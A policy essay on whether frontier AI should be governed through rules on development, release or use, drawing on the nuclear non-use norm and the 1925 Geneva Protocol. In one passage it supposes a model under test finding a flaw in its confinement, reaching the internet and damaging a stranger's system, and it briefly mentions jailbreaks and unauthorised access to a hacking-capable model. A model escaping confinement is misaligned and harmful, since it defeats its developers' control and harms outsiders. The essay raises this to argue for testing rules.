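# Governing the Deployment and Use of Frontier AI Separately from Its Development

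## What rules on development, release and use each cover

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Governments can restrict how companies build these models, restrict who gets access to them once they exist, or leave both alone and forbid particular uses. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the media describe all of this as "AI legislation". This single label makes it hard to see what a given law could prevent.

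The distinction between rules on development, release and use matters most to people who hope to leave development unrestricted. Their usual precedent is nuclear weapons, which states built and kept improving but have not used in war since 1945. Many people credit a use norm, meaning a shared expectation, written or unwritten, that nobody will use a technology in a certain way. If rules on the release and use of AI could prevent harmful uses in a similar way, governments would have less need to limit research. How far they could do so depends on what each kind of rule covers.

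Development covers the research, training and testing that produce a model. Release means giving people outside the developer access to it, whether a chosen few or everyone. A developer can also use a model internally, for its own work, before releasing it or without ever releasing it. Deployment includes both release and internal use. Development rules govern whether or how a company may train and test a model. Deployment rules govern who may get access to a finished model and with what safeguards, and use rules govern what a person, company or state may do with it.

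Statutes do not always follow this vocabulary. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use "deploy" only for making a model available to a third party. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) shows that the two laws cover internal use in separate provisions. SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026, and according to Just Security, the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

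### From training to release

Developers start by pre-training a model, which means feeding it enormous quantities of text, images or other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that this takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

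Because pre-training takes so much hardware, lawmakers can set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), which only a handful of models had exceeded when legislators proposed it, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025). They suggest 10^26 as a possible threshold for Britain. Above the threshold, a law can require the developer to register, report its plans, protect the weights or obtain a licence, and in the extreme case it can forbid the training run.

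The threshold measures effort, which is a rough guide to danger and may be getting rougher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computation when a model is used, which does not count as training. Ritchie and colleagues accept that any threshold will need to be adjusted and used alongside other measures.

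After pre-training, developers fine-tune a model by training it further on narrower material. They might train a general model on a large set of X-ray images, or teach it to decline harmful requests. A development rule can require developers to teach the model to refuse such requests, or to remove dangerous material from the training data. But some companies let customers fine-tune their models further, and anyone with the weights can do so without permission, so the model in use may differ from the one that was tested.

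Testing overlaps with development, release and use. A rule can require tests for particular dangerous abilities, give outside examiners access, or set conditions for testing, such as the use of isolated computers. It cannot require complete testing, because a general-purpose model might turn out to be good at almost anything.

The next stage is use inside the company, which often begins before any customer sees the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers using highly capable models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. The internal version may differ considerably from the public one. Kwon and Casper describe variants that comply with any request, and permissions that no customer gets, such as the power to start new training runs. Rules on internal use can require reports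 or risk assessments, but it is hard to define when they begin to apply, because a company can go from experimenting with a model to relying on it daily without a clear deployment date.

Release comes in degrees. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual, gated and hosted access among the options. In a limited release, the developer picks the recipients. In a general release, anyone may sign up, but the model usually stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can filter and log traffic and cut users off. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, and the developer cannot recall them. A deployment rule can set conditions for each step, such as passed tests, identity checks or a waiting period. In 2026 the US government had OpenAI stage the release of GPT-5.6 and made Anthropic suspend access to two models, as reported in Axios' *AI access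 fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

Hosted access still lets others copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself, but it can pass a closed model's abilities to people its developer never approved.

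### A model that finds software flaws

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, illustrates the differences. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this. The skill emerged alongside general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. This is a clear example of a dual-use capability, one that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so that defenders could start work before similar models became widely available.

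These claims come from Anthropic's researchers describing their own product, and the head of its rival OpenAI called the publicity "fear-based marketing". It is harder to dismiss Mozilla's use of the model to identify and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Skills that nobody planned are hard to cover with development rules. A ban on training models to attack computers would not have applied to Mythos Preview, because it wasn't trained for that purpose. A cap on all large training runs could have prevented the model, but also the Firefox patches.

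Suppose a thief copies the weights of such a model from the developer's servers. Conditions on release do not constrain the thief, who never asked for access and whose copy runs without the filters and logs around the hosted service. Use rules still make the thief's break-ins a crime, but ordinary enforcement needs a defendant whom the authorities can identify and reach. The Institute for Law & AI counts foreign adversaries and anonymous attackers among those who are difficult or impossible to reach. A development rule would have helped if it had required the developer to guard the weights from the moment training produced something worth stealing. Such a rule is modest and does not restrict the training itself.

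Limited release creates a milder version of the same problem. A few members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them worked for a contractor of Anthropic's, in Quiroz-Gutierrez's account, and the group had reportedly not used the model for attacks. They got into a running service, and no one has reported that they took the weights, so the episode is evidence about unauthorised access more than about theft. It suggests that a deployment rule limiting who can use a model is only as effective as the least careful organisation with access.

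Use rules are best suited to misuse by customers. Breaking into other people's computers is illegal whatever the tool, and account records may help a prosecutor identify the offender. But punishment comes after the damage, which could be severe if the target was a power grid. A deployment rule can act sooner by requiring the developer to check who its customers are, watch for suspicious requests, or widen access in steps. These safeguards sometimes fail. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, describe "jailbreaks", prompts that lead a model to act in ways its developer discouraged. A request to find the flaws in a program can also look the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. A development rule can require the company to test whether a model can find such flaws before releasing it, and to train it to refuse some requests, but this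 doesn't solve the problem of distinguishing owners from attackers.

If a company, or a few of its employees, used an unreleased model to attack a competitor's network, rules that apply only after release would not cover it. Laws against hacking would still apply, but the attack would be hard to detect. User reports, outside research and press coverage provide information about released products, whereas Kwon and Casper argue that outsiders learn about internal use only when the company chooses to tell them. Lawmakers can narrow this gap by writing deployment rules that cover employees' access as well as customers' and require logs that an inspector can read.

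A model can cause harm during testing without anyone misusing it. For example, it might find a flaw in the software that confines it, get onto the internet and damage a stranger's system. In that case nobody has released the model or put it to a forbidden use, and the engineers were trying to keep it confined. The stranger may be able to sue for compensation, but that doesn't prevent the damage. Only a rule about how developers test, covering isolation, network connections and supervision, applies early enough to do so.

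### The case for regulating use

Of the three kinds of rule, only development rules bear on all four situations. That does not settle the argument, because interventions early in the chain are also blunter, as the Institute for Law & AI puts it, since the people who make and enforce them know least about what anyone will do with the model. A regulator has something definite to measure when a hospital, a bank or a police force uses AI for a known purpose.

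Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, proposes a policy based entirely on rules on use. He wrote for a16z, the venture capital firm of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, which invests in technology companies and stands to gain from lighter rules on them. Fortune (2025) reported that the firm was backing a $100 million network of political action committees against AI regulation that the industry finds cumbersome, and the two founders each gave $12.5 million, according to Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). These interests are a reason to check the steps of his argument, though they don't make it wrong.

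Perault starts with how the law has treated earlier technologies. He observes that no single law governs how manufacturers build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable for the crime. Lawmakers likewise left alone the internet's basic protocols, the shared technical rules that carry web pages and email, and held the people who built on them accountable. If someone hurts another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker rather than creating rules for making hammers.

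He also argues that rules on building models would entrench the leading firms, because large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and startups cannot. He doubts that such rules protect anybody directly. Fraud committed with AI is already a crime, and he thinks prosecutors lack the training and staff to pursue it. He leaves room for new laws where evidence shows a risk and the benefits exceed the costs. In a podcast episode a year later, a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, he and two colleagues argued for concentrating on harmful uses until people better understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the dangers it adds to those of existing tools. They said development rules are hard to define, easy to evade and soon out of date.

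Perault's argument is persuasive for fraud, discrimination and most consumer harms, where laws already exist. The hammer analogy fits the software-flaw model less well. A hammer's maker knows what it can do, improving a hammer does not give it new abilities, and no one can copy it a million times in an afternoon. Perault's argument also assumes there is a defendant in court, but someone who steals the weights may never be brought to one.

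Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, reaches a similar division by a different argument. Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and a former under secretary in the US Department of Energy, distinguishes regulating the application of AI within a country from regulating the development of ever more capable systems at the global frontier. Regulating applications, such as those in hiring, lending, medical diagnosis or policing, is feasible and already under way. But he argues that no single jurisdiction can control what capabilities exist, because verification is difficult, states are self-interested and AI's benefits are broad. He thinks people who speak of "regulating AI" as one project confuse the two tasks, and so make regulating development look achievable because regulating applications is.

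Perault thinks rules on development are unwise, while Koonin thinks they will not work as a means of global restraint. Koonin would still require frontier developers in the United States to document capabilities, safety evaluations and incidents, and to open those records to a government body. This duty would apply regardless of what the developers' customers do. His two categories do not clearly cover release. Mandatory safety tests before release neither regulate a use such as hiring or lending nor limit training, so a government that accepted his distinction would still have to decide whether to control release. Koonin expects such tests to be ineffective because the risks are too broad and the technology changes too fast.

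### The case for acting earlier

The argument for intervening before use took shape in 2023, in the months after ChatGPT made general-purpose models famous. Anderljung and colleagues judged that the models then in service did not yet appear to pose severe risks to public safety, but they were concerned about the next generations. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so this side had commercial interests too. Critics objected that such rules would centralise power, a concern similar to Perault's worry about startups.

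The paper gave three reasons why frontier models differ from other software. The first, which it called the unexpected capabilities problem, is that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably, and developers can fail to notice them both during training and after release. Users had found, for instance, that asking a model to reason step by step markedly improved its performance. If nobody knows what a model can do, a rule that lists forbidden uses in a few sensitive industries will miss some of the ways the model can hurt people. The paper acknowledged that researchers disputed whether abilities really appear suddenly as models grow. Whether or not they do, the unplanned hacking skill of Mythos Preview fits the paper's prediction well.

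Their deployment safety problem is that safeguards on a released model fail. Developers must defend against attackers who keep changing their methods, and against uses of abilities that the developers have not discovered. The proliferation problem is that capabilities spread through open release, imitation or theft. At the time, creating a top model cost tens of millions of dollars and running one cost vastly less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. After Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, copies were on several public websites within a week. The authors also noted that a model could be stolen before its release.

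From this they concluded that regulation should cover a model's whole life, from development through release to the changes people make afterwards. They proposed setting safety standards, requiring registration and reporting so that governments could see what companies were building, and enforcing the rules, possibly through licences. They called rules for particular sectors valuable but expected them to leave some of the gravest risks uncovered.

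From 2022 the British government held that existing regulators should oversee the uses of AI and not the technology itself. Ritchie and colleagues trace how that position weakened after ChatGPT's release. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the few companies with the most powerful models, but had not introduced them by 2025, when they wrote. They respond to calls to regulate only uses by arguing that regulation in most fields covers both the technology and its use. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, a doctor must prescribe it properly, and the patient may not sell it on. Aircraft makers, airlines and pilots are each responsible for their own part of a flight. Electricity, often compared to AI as a general-purpose technology, is also highly regulated. Ritchie and colleagues add that developers can alter training data or teach a model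 to refuse requests, which their customers mostly cannot do.

The reply answers Perault's historical examples with closer ones, but they prove less about development than they may seem to. Medicines need approval before they can be sold, which is a precedent for rules on deployment. Kwon and Casper offer a closer parallel for development, pointing out that American drug companies must submit their trial protocols to the regulator before and during testing, and that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. Koonin objects to the medical comparison because a drug regulator judges a discrete product with a known composition and a testable mechanism, which a frontier model is not. Ritchie and colleagues concede that companies may leave a country with a small market if it asks for more than others do.

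Some writers, including Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers as companies instead of choosing whether to regulate development, release or use. This changes whom the law addresses, but someone must still decide whether a company's duties begin at training, at release or at neither.

Analogies alone cannot show whether rules on release and use would suffice without limits on development. That depends on three questions, whose answers vary by technology. The first is whether actors follow the norm on use under pressure, such as when a war is going badly or a competitor is about to pull ahead. The second is whether the capability spreads despite non-proliferation, the attempt to limit which actors acquire a technology. If it does, restraint depends on the norm and on whoever can enforce it. The third is whether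 harm can occur before the rules apply, while developers still hold the technology.

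## Nuclear weapons and the norm against using them

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Few people expected this. In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. At the height of the arms race in the 1980s, states had nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons and military plans to use them.

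For this record to support leaving AI development unrestricted, a norm must have kept leaders from using nuclear weapons. If they held back because they feared retaliation, or because very few of them had the weapons, policymakers could not count on a norm on the use of AI to have the same result.

### How non-use began

At first the atomic bomb carried no special stigma. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, reports that about 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the attacks on Japan. The Allies had already destroyed whole cities with ordinary bombs. Their firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, while the Hiroshima bomb immediately killed 70,000 to 80,000. US Air Force planners saw the atomic bomb as an addition to this kind of bombing. Poison gas was a different precedent, because armies had used it in the First World War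 but mostly refrained in the Second. In June 1945 a group of atomic scientists suggested that public disapproval might rule out the atomic bomb in the same way.

President Harry Truman, who had ordered the attacks, soon began to treat the bomb as exceptional. The day after Nagasaki he halted further atomic bombing, telling his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he gave custody of the weapons to a civilian commission instead of the armed forces. The United Nations called for their elimination the same year. In 1948 one of its commissions grouped them with chemical and biological weapons in a new category, weapons of mass destruction.

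The Korean War tested this distinction. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States came to the South's defence, and late that year China sent its army against the Americans. China had no nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union, which had tested its first bomb only in 1949, was far behind the United States. If only fear of retaliation held nuclear states back, one would expect the United States to have used the bomb in this war.

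Truman recoiled from the idea of using atomic weapons in the Korean War. Dwight Eisenhower, who succeeded him in January 1953, led an administration that seriously considered using them to end the war. According to Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), some senior officials discussed this openly and introduced plans for it. Many in the administration thought the bomb could stop a Chinese counteroffensive, but Eisenhower worried about how people would react at home and abroad. One American official observed that atomic and conventional bombing might achieve the same military results but have vastly different effects on world opinion. Neither president had used the bomb by the time an armistice stopped the fighting in July 1953.

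Tannenwald accepts that more mundane factors can also produce non-use, including scarcity of bombs, lack of readiness and chance. Some of the best evidence that moral opinion mattered comes from officials who resented it. In the spring of 1953 the State Department saw a need to "reduce the moral stigma" of atomic weapons, and that October the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that the government had to find some way to remove the taboo. These officials had no reason to invent an obstacle to a policy they wanted. They knew that a great many people thought using the bomb was wrong, though they didn't think so themselves.

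The Joint Chiefs of Staff worried that Korea had set a precedent, and the administration spent the next five years trying to undo it. An October 1953 policy document declared nuclear weapons available for use like any other munitions. In December 1954 NATO adopted plans to use small nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked with conventional forces. Dulles argued in speeches and articles that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons was false, and that newer nuclear weapons could confine their damage to chosen targets.

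The campaign failed. American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive fallout around the world, and scientists found strontium-90, which can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. Protest movements grew in North America, Western Europe and Japan. From the mid-1950s most Americans told pollsters they opposed using nuclear weapons first. By August 1958 Eisenhower was telling his advisers that the new thermonuclear weapons were less powerful than world opinion. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing that year and banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963.

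Powerful states do not always set international norms. The United States, the leading nuclear power, opposed the norm against using nuclear weapons for about fifteen years, while protesters and states without the bomb pressed for it. The Soviet Union helped by repeatedly proposing a ban on use, which American officials regarded as propaganda because the Soviets were building their own arsenal. The norm still took a long time to develop, and it began to form only after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapon did.

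The United States did not use nuclear weapons in later wars either. In Vietnam it dropped conventional bombs with the explosive force of dozens of Hiroshima bombs on an enemy that could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth* (Schwartz 2024) quotes Richard Nixon as saying that using nuclear weapons there would have caused an uproar and damaged American foreign policy "on all fronts". Iraq also had no nuclear weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. Tannenwald argues that a small nuclear weapon would have been militarily useful against Iraqi troops in the desert without killing many civilians. But the American-led coalition was winning easily with conventional weapons, so it had little temptation to use one. Korea and Vietnam are better tests of the norm, because the United States failed to win either war.

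### Why leaders held back

Tannenwald explains the non-use of nuclear weapons partly by a taboo, a shared belief that nobody may use them first. Because the taboo is a belief rather than a behaviour, a long run of non-use does not prove that it exists. At full strength, it would keep leaders from even considering first use. It applies equally to every nuclear weapon, however small. Tannenwald argues that non-use cannot be explained without the taboo, but she does not claim that it explains all or even most of the record, and she thinks luck also played a part.

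Critics reply that a real taboo has no exceptions. Eisenhower's officials discussed using the bomb at length, so whatever restrained them in 1953 was weaker than a taboo. Some scholars instead call non-use a "tradition", which states maintain because breaking it would damage their reputation and change what others do. This description fits the Korean War better, while Tannenwald's account fits the following decades, when she finds little evidence that senior American officials seriously considered deliberate use.

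A different moral explanation starts from the much older rule that armies must not target civilians, or kill them out of proportion to a military goal. An army could hardly use a large nuclear weapon without breaking this rule. But the rule concerns civilian deaths, whatever weapon causes them, so it would permit a nuclear strike on a fleet at sea.

Most people would first explain the non-use of nuclear weapons by deterrence. Deterrence depends on how much damage retaliation would do and on whether the enemy believes the threat, and a threat can be devastating without being believable. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz held that the damage from nuclear retaliation would be so great that even a small chance of it is enough to deter anyone. Critics of Eisenhower's policy of massive retaliation thought nobody would believe a threat that left the United States to choose between surrender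 and suicide. Whichever of these matters more, deterrence explains why the Americans and Soviets never attacked each other much better than it explains why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, although a state without nuclear weapons may have an ally that has them.

Leaders may also fear setting a precedent. A state that uses nuclear weapons against an enemy that can't retaliate makes it easier for others to use them later, perhaps against that state or its allies. This motive is self-interested, but it doesn't depend on the victim's ability to retaliate, so it can explain restraint where deterrence cannot.

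John Mueller, another political scientist, goes further and doubts that the non-use of nuclear weapons needs a special explanation. He argues that developed countries were becoming less willing to fight major wars of any kind after 1914, and that the bomb was irrelevant. Tannenwald answers that nuclear states fought hard in many smaller wars and still did not use their most powerful weapons.

These explanations often lead to the same predictions about the past, but to different ones about newer weapons that are smaller and more accurate. A Minuteman III missile, the mainstay of America's land-based force, carries a 300-kiloton warhead and typically lands within 120 to 200 metres of its target. The B61-12 bomb can have a yield as low as 0.3 kilotons and may land within five metres. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have estimated that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill three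 to four million people if it used Minuteman missiles, and perhaps as few as 700 if it used precise low-yield weapons.

If fear of retaliation restrains leaders, small nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely, because a limited strike might provoke only a limited response. If the credibility of threats matters more, these weapons make nuclear war less likely, because an enemy will more readily believe a threat to use them. If there is a true taboo, they make no difference, because it covers nuclear weapons of any size. If concern for civilians restrains leaders, they make nuclear war more likely, because the main objection no longer applies to a strike that kills few civilians.

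People also argue about norms, and a new technology can change who wins. In the 1980s America's Catholic bishops condemned deterrence because it relied on mass slaughter. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter used the same concern to argue for more precise nuclear weapons, which would kill fewer people unintentionally. Campaigners who describe the bomb as uniquely indiscriminate can be answered the same way today. Something similar has already happened to the norm against assassination. Once drones could hit individuals at little risk to the attacker, governments began to defend "targeted killing" as self-defence that spared civilians.

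### What the public would accept

For a long time the evidence about the taboo came from archives and memoirs. Since 2013 researchers have also run survey experiments, in which they give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of a story and compare the answers. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about attacking an al-Qaeda laboratory that was working on atomic weapons. Respondents had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, and they became much more willing to use them when nuclear weapons were more likely than conventional ones to destroy the target. Those who objected mainly feared setting a precedent that might lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

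In 2017, Sagan and Valentino presented Americans with a harsher choice. They described a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would kill 100,000 civilians, or two million in another version, but spare American soldiers a long ground campaign. A majority of Americans approved of the strike. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the experiment in 2020 with added questions about ethics and the laws of war, and concluded that norms against targeting civilians do significantly constrain American opinion. They also criticized the original for offering respondents only two options, a nuclear strike or a costly ground war, when real governments usually have others.

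Schwartz ran four experiments in 2021, one of which addressed this complaint. He used the two earlier scenarios but varied which country carried out the strike, because American officials had long assumed that foreigners, including allies, would be appalled. In the terrorism scenario, the strike destroyed an Islamic State atomic laboratory and unintentionally killed 1,000 civilians. Of about 800 Americans surveyed, 53.8 percent approved when the attacker was the United States, 54.3 percent when it was France, 44 percent when it was Pakistan and about 40 percent when it was Russia. Of more than 650 Indians given the same story, 55.7 percent approved of an Indian strike and 54.5 percent of an American one. Across the experiments, support for a nuclear strike by a foreign country ranged from 37 to 54 percent.

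The Iran scenario, tested on about 900 Americans, gave a more mixed result. When the United States was the attacker, 53.7 percent said they would approve of a strike on the Iranian city, but only 40.1 percent preferred it to continuing the ground war. When Schwartz offered withdrawing the troops as the alternative, only about a third still preferred the bomb. These results give Carpenter and Montgomery some support. Schwartz thinks approval matters more than preference, because politicians care more about whether voters will object afterwards than about what they would have chosen beforehand. That seems right for a leader who has already decided to use the bomb and wants to know how voters will react, but the public's preference for other options matters to a leader who is still choosing.

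His last experiment comes closest to measuring the norm. He told more than 900 Americans about an attack on the terrorist laboratory and varied whether the weapon was nuclear or conventional. When the United States was the attacker, 72.8 percent approved of the conventional strike and 62.9 percent of the nuclear one, a gap of about ten points. Support for a Russian attack was much lower, and his figures imply a gap of between two and three points. The attacker's identity therefore affected approval more than the type of weapon did.

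Schwartz points out that none of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, and support might have been lower if they had. The stories also emphasised the military benefits of a strike. Such scenarios are meant to test the norm severely, and a large minority of respondents still rejected nuclear use. His data are stronger evidence against the claim that nuclear use is unthinkable than against the claim that a norm exists.

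Researchers have since tested what would change people's minds. In a 2025 study by Sagan and Valentino, respondents read arguments for and against nuclear use together, as they would in a real debate. According to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an account from CISAC, the Stanford research centre that Sagan co-directs, counterarguments largely cancelled the effect of most messages, but the warning about precedent still lowered support. Legal and moral arguments did much less. This matches what opponents of nuclear use said in 2013. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), based on experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, found that even people opposed to nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the projected number of American military deaths rose.

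### Opinion since the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's threats during its war in Ukraine gave researchers a reason to check whether nuclear rhetoric weakens the norm. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco's *From Moscow with a Mushroom Cloud* reports a survey of a representative sample of Russians, conducted before the full-scale invasion of 2022. Respondents considered a war with NATO in the Baltics in which Moscow might use a nuclear weapon to force NATO to back down. They were significantly more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than of a conventional one.

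After the invasion they repeated the exercise and found no significant change in support for nuclear use against NATO. *New Publication*, Peace Research Center Prague's summary of the study, gives their interpretation that two effects may have cancelled out, as Russians had become more used to the idea of nuclear use but also more afraid of NATO's retaliation. If so, the norm against nuclear use has weakened, and stronger deterrence has kept overall support from rising.

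Smetana and Onderco also found that 71 percent of Russians would oppose a nuclear strike on a military target in Ukraine, even if the strategic stakes were high, according to the Arms Control Association's *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*. Some 64 percent rejected even a demonstration explosion meant to frighten the enemy without attacking anyone. Concern for civilians can't easily explain this result, so it supports the idea of a bright line against any use of nuclear weapons, though fear of NATO's response could produce the same answer. People in a repressive state may also be guarded with pollsters, but it isn't obvious which way this would bias the answers, since prominent Russians were openly calling for nuclear strikes.

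*Hawks in the making* surveyed the same group of Europeans in September 2020 and June 2022. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, they were more favourable to nuclear deterrence and more willing to see nuclear weapons used. A broader study now under way, *Investigating the strength of the "nuclear taboo" after Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (2026), repeats earlier experiments with 13,200 respondents, including samples in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India. It was presented at a conference in June, but the abstract describes only the design and gives no results.

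### From the public to leaders

Leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so public opinion matters only if leaders think like the public or listen to it. On whether they think alike, Schwartz cites Joshua Kertzer's review of 162 experiments run on both the public and elites. In over 98 percent of them, changing the scenario moved both groups in the same direction. This supports using public surveys to learn which considerations matter. But it doesn't show that the two groups start from the same level of support, and a president who would have to give the order may feel differently from someone filling in an online form.

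Leaders do seem to respond to public opinion about using nuclear weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *Nuclear taboo* describes an experiment in which public support made policymakers more willing to endorse using them first, with weaker effects for retaliation. Historically, Eisenhower, Dulles and Nixon each cited public reaction as an obstacle to using nuclear weapons.

If the surveys are right, these men overestimated how angry other people would be, and part of the restraint since 1945 may have come from that mistake. A mistaken belief can restrain leaders as well as a true one until somebody corrects it, and Schwartz acknowledges that leaders who learn of findings like his may revise their views. A norm against use that depends on such a belief can therefore be fragile even if it has lasted for decades.

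### Limits on who may have the bomb

States restricted who could build nuclear weapons as well as their use, so the nuclear record is not a clean example of restricting use alone. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states may keep nuclear weapons until complete disarmament, and all other members must do without them. Four other states have nuclear weapons today. These nine states have improved and enlarged their arsenals, so for them the norm against use has coexisted with active development. But the great majority of governments have never had the weapons they would need to break the norm.

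Defenders of a pure use norm could point out that non-use is older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Truman and Eisenhower held back in Korea when no agreement limited who could have the bomb. But only three countries had tested one by then, and only five by 1968. The scarce material and large industrial effort needed to build a bomb kept the number low before any treaty did. There has never been a time when dozens of states or private groups had nuclear weapons and only a norm kept them from using them, so nobody knows what would have happened.

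The political scientists Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager call this combination NPT+, meaning non-proliferation plus norms of use. When fewer states have nuclear weapons, there are fewer leaders to persuade not to use them and fewer chances for one to break the norm. The norm in turn makes it safer for other states to go without nuclear weapons. From 1978 the nuclear powers gave political assurances about not using them against non-nuclear members of the treaty. Sweden and Switzerland once assumed they would acquire the bomb because they saw it as simply the latest weapon, but they no longer think this way. Without some confidence that nuclear states would refrain from using their weapons, many more governments would presumably have wanted their own.

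Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager have doubts about applying this regime to AI, and both halves of it present difficulties. The treaty lets a government that gives up nuclear weapons keep nuclear power. A government that gave up frontier models would lose tools for medicine, research and business as well as a weapon, so the bargain would have to offer much more in return. The nuclear treaty also divides states into those that may have the weapons and those that may not. Resentment of this division, and the slow pace of disarmament, led 122 states to support a further treaty in 2017 that bans possession, which none of the nuclear powers has joined. A similar division between AI powers and other states would probably provoke at least as much resistance.

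A norm against use depends on an act that everyone can recognise. A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else, and governments usually have a good idea who caused it. With a model that finds flaws in software, the forbidden use may look just like the permitted one until the damage appears, and the victim may never learn who was responsible. This weakens the fear of retaliation. It also weakens the worry about precedent, which has the firmest support in the surveys, because an attack that nobody notices or can trace sets no clear precedent. Concern for civilians would still apply, but an attacker can claim that a narrow operation harms very few people, as with precise nuclear weapons. A norm is more likely to hold against a spectacular attack, such as a state disabling another country's power grid in peacetime, than against thousands of smaller intrusions.

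Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model for AI altogether, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. They argue that a regime designed to keep one kind of weapon from most countries is therefore the wrong place to start. Physical differences add to their case, since inspectors can look for enriched uranium and reactors, whereas copying model weights costs almost nothing.

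The best reply accepts this point for finished models but not for their development. Nuclear technology is also dual-use, and governments responded by controlling the steps that lead to a bomb while allowing reactors. Governments could similarly monitor the specialised chips needed to train a frontier model, because they are physical and scarce. If such chips remain necessary and scarce, the useful part of the nuclear precedent is the control of materials. The comparison then holds, but it does not help those who hoped to avoid limits on development, because rules about chips and training runs are such limits. These rules would also do little about a dangerous model whose weights were already public.

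The norm against using nuclear weapons never covered the harm from testing them. Tannenwald defines use as dropping or launching a nuclear weapon in any circumstances other than testing. The strontium-90 found in milk came from tests that the nuclear powers carried out while observing the tradition of non-use. To stop this contamination, governments needed a separate agreement about how they developed their weapons. That agreement, the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests, was the first ban on testing any weapon.

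## Bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines

Chemical weapons test a rule on use more directly than nuclear weapons do. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germs in war, but not their development, production or stockpiling. Any country with a chemical industry could make gas, so a scarcity of materials did not limit the number of possible users.

German troops released a cloud of chlorine near Ypres in Belgium in April 1915, during the First World War, and other armies soon followed. By late 1918 half of all shells fired contained chemicals, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The History of Chemical Warfare*. It estimates that gas killed many tens of thousands of people during the war and injured up to a million.

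### How the Geneva Protocol came to cover only use

*The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2026) recounts that the diplomats who wrote the Protocol had tried to go further than banning use. In 1920 Britain raised the subject of gas at the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. The League's military advisers answered that limits on peacetime production would not prevent use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. A French delegate, René Viviani, thought nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture. But he expected this to be even harder than with guns, because many of the chemicals in the gases had ordinary commercial uses.

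In May 1925, at a Geneva conference on the arms trade, the United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Delegates from countries without a chemical industry objected that they would be unable to buy gas while their rivals kept making it. Nobody had a good way to distinguish gas meant for war from chemicals for industry. Italy's delegate argued that a ban on trade was worth little unless states also gave up chemical warfare. The conference had no authority to negotiate disarmament, and its members did not want to wait for one that did, so they wrote a separate one-page agreement on the use of gas. Poland persuaded them to include germs, which it said were cheaper than gas and easier to make in secret.

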